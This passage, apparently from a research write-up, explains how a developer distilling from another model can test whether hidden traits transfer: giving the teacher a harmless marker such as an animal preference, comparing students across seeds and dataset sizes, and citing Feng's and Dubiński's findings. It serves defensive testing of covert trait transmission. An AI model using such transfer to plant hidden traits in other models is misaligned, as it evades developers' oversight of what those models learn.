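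A developer who wants to train on another model's outputs can test the actual procedure. They could give the teacher a harmless marker, such as a preference for an unusual animal, train a student as planned, and compare it with a student trained on outputs from an unmarked teacher. They should repeat this with several seeds and at the full dataset size, because Feng's results show that a trait can be absent at 10,000 examples and strong at 500,000. If the marker did not transfer, the result would still cover only traits that transfer no more easily than the marker. In Dubiński's experiments, students learned to count letters better from a teacher's ordinary text, but acquired an arbitrary numerical skill only when they trained on the teacher's probabilities.
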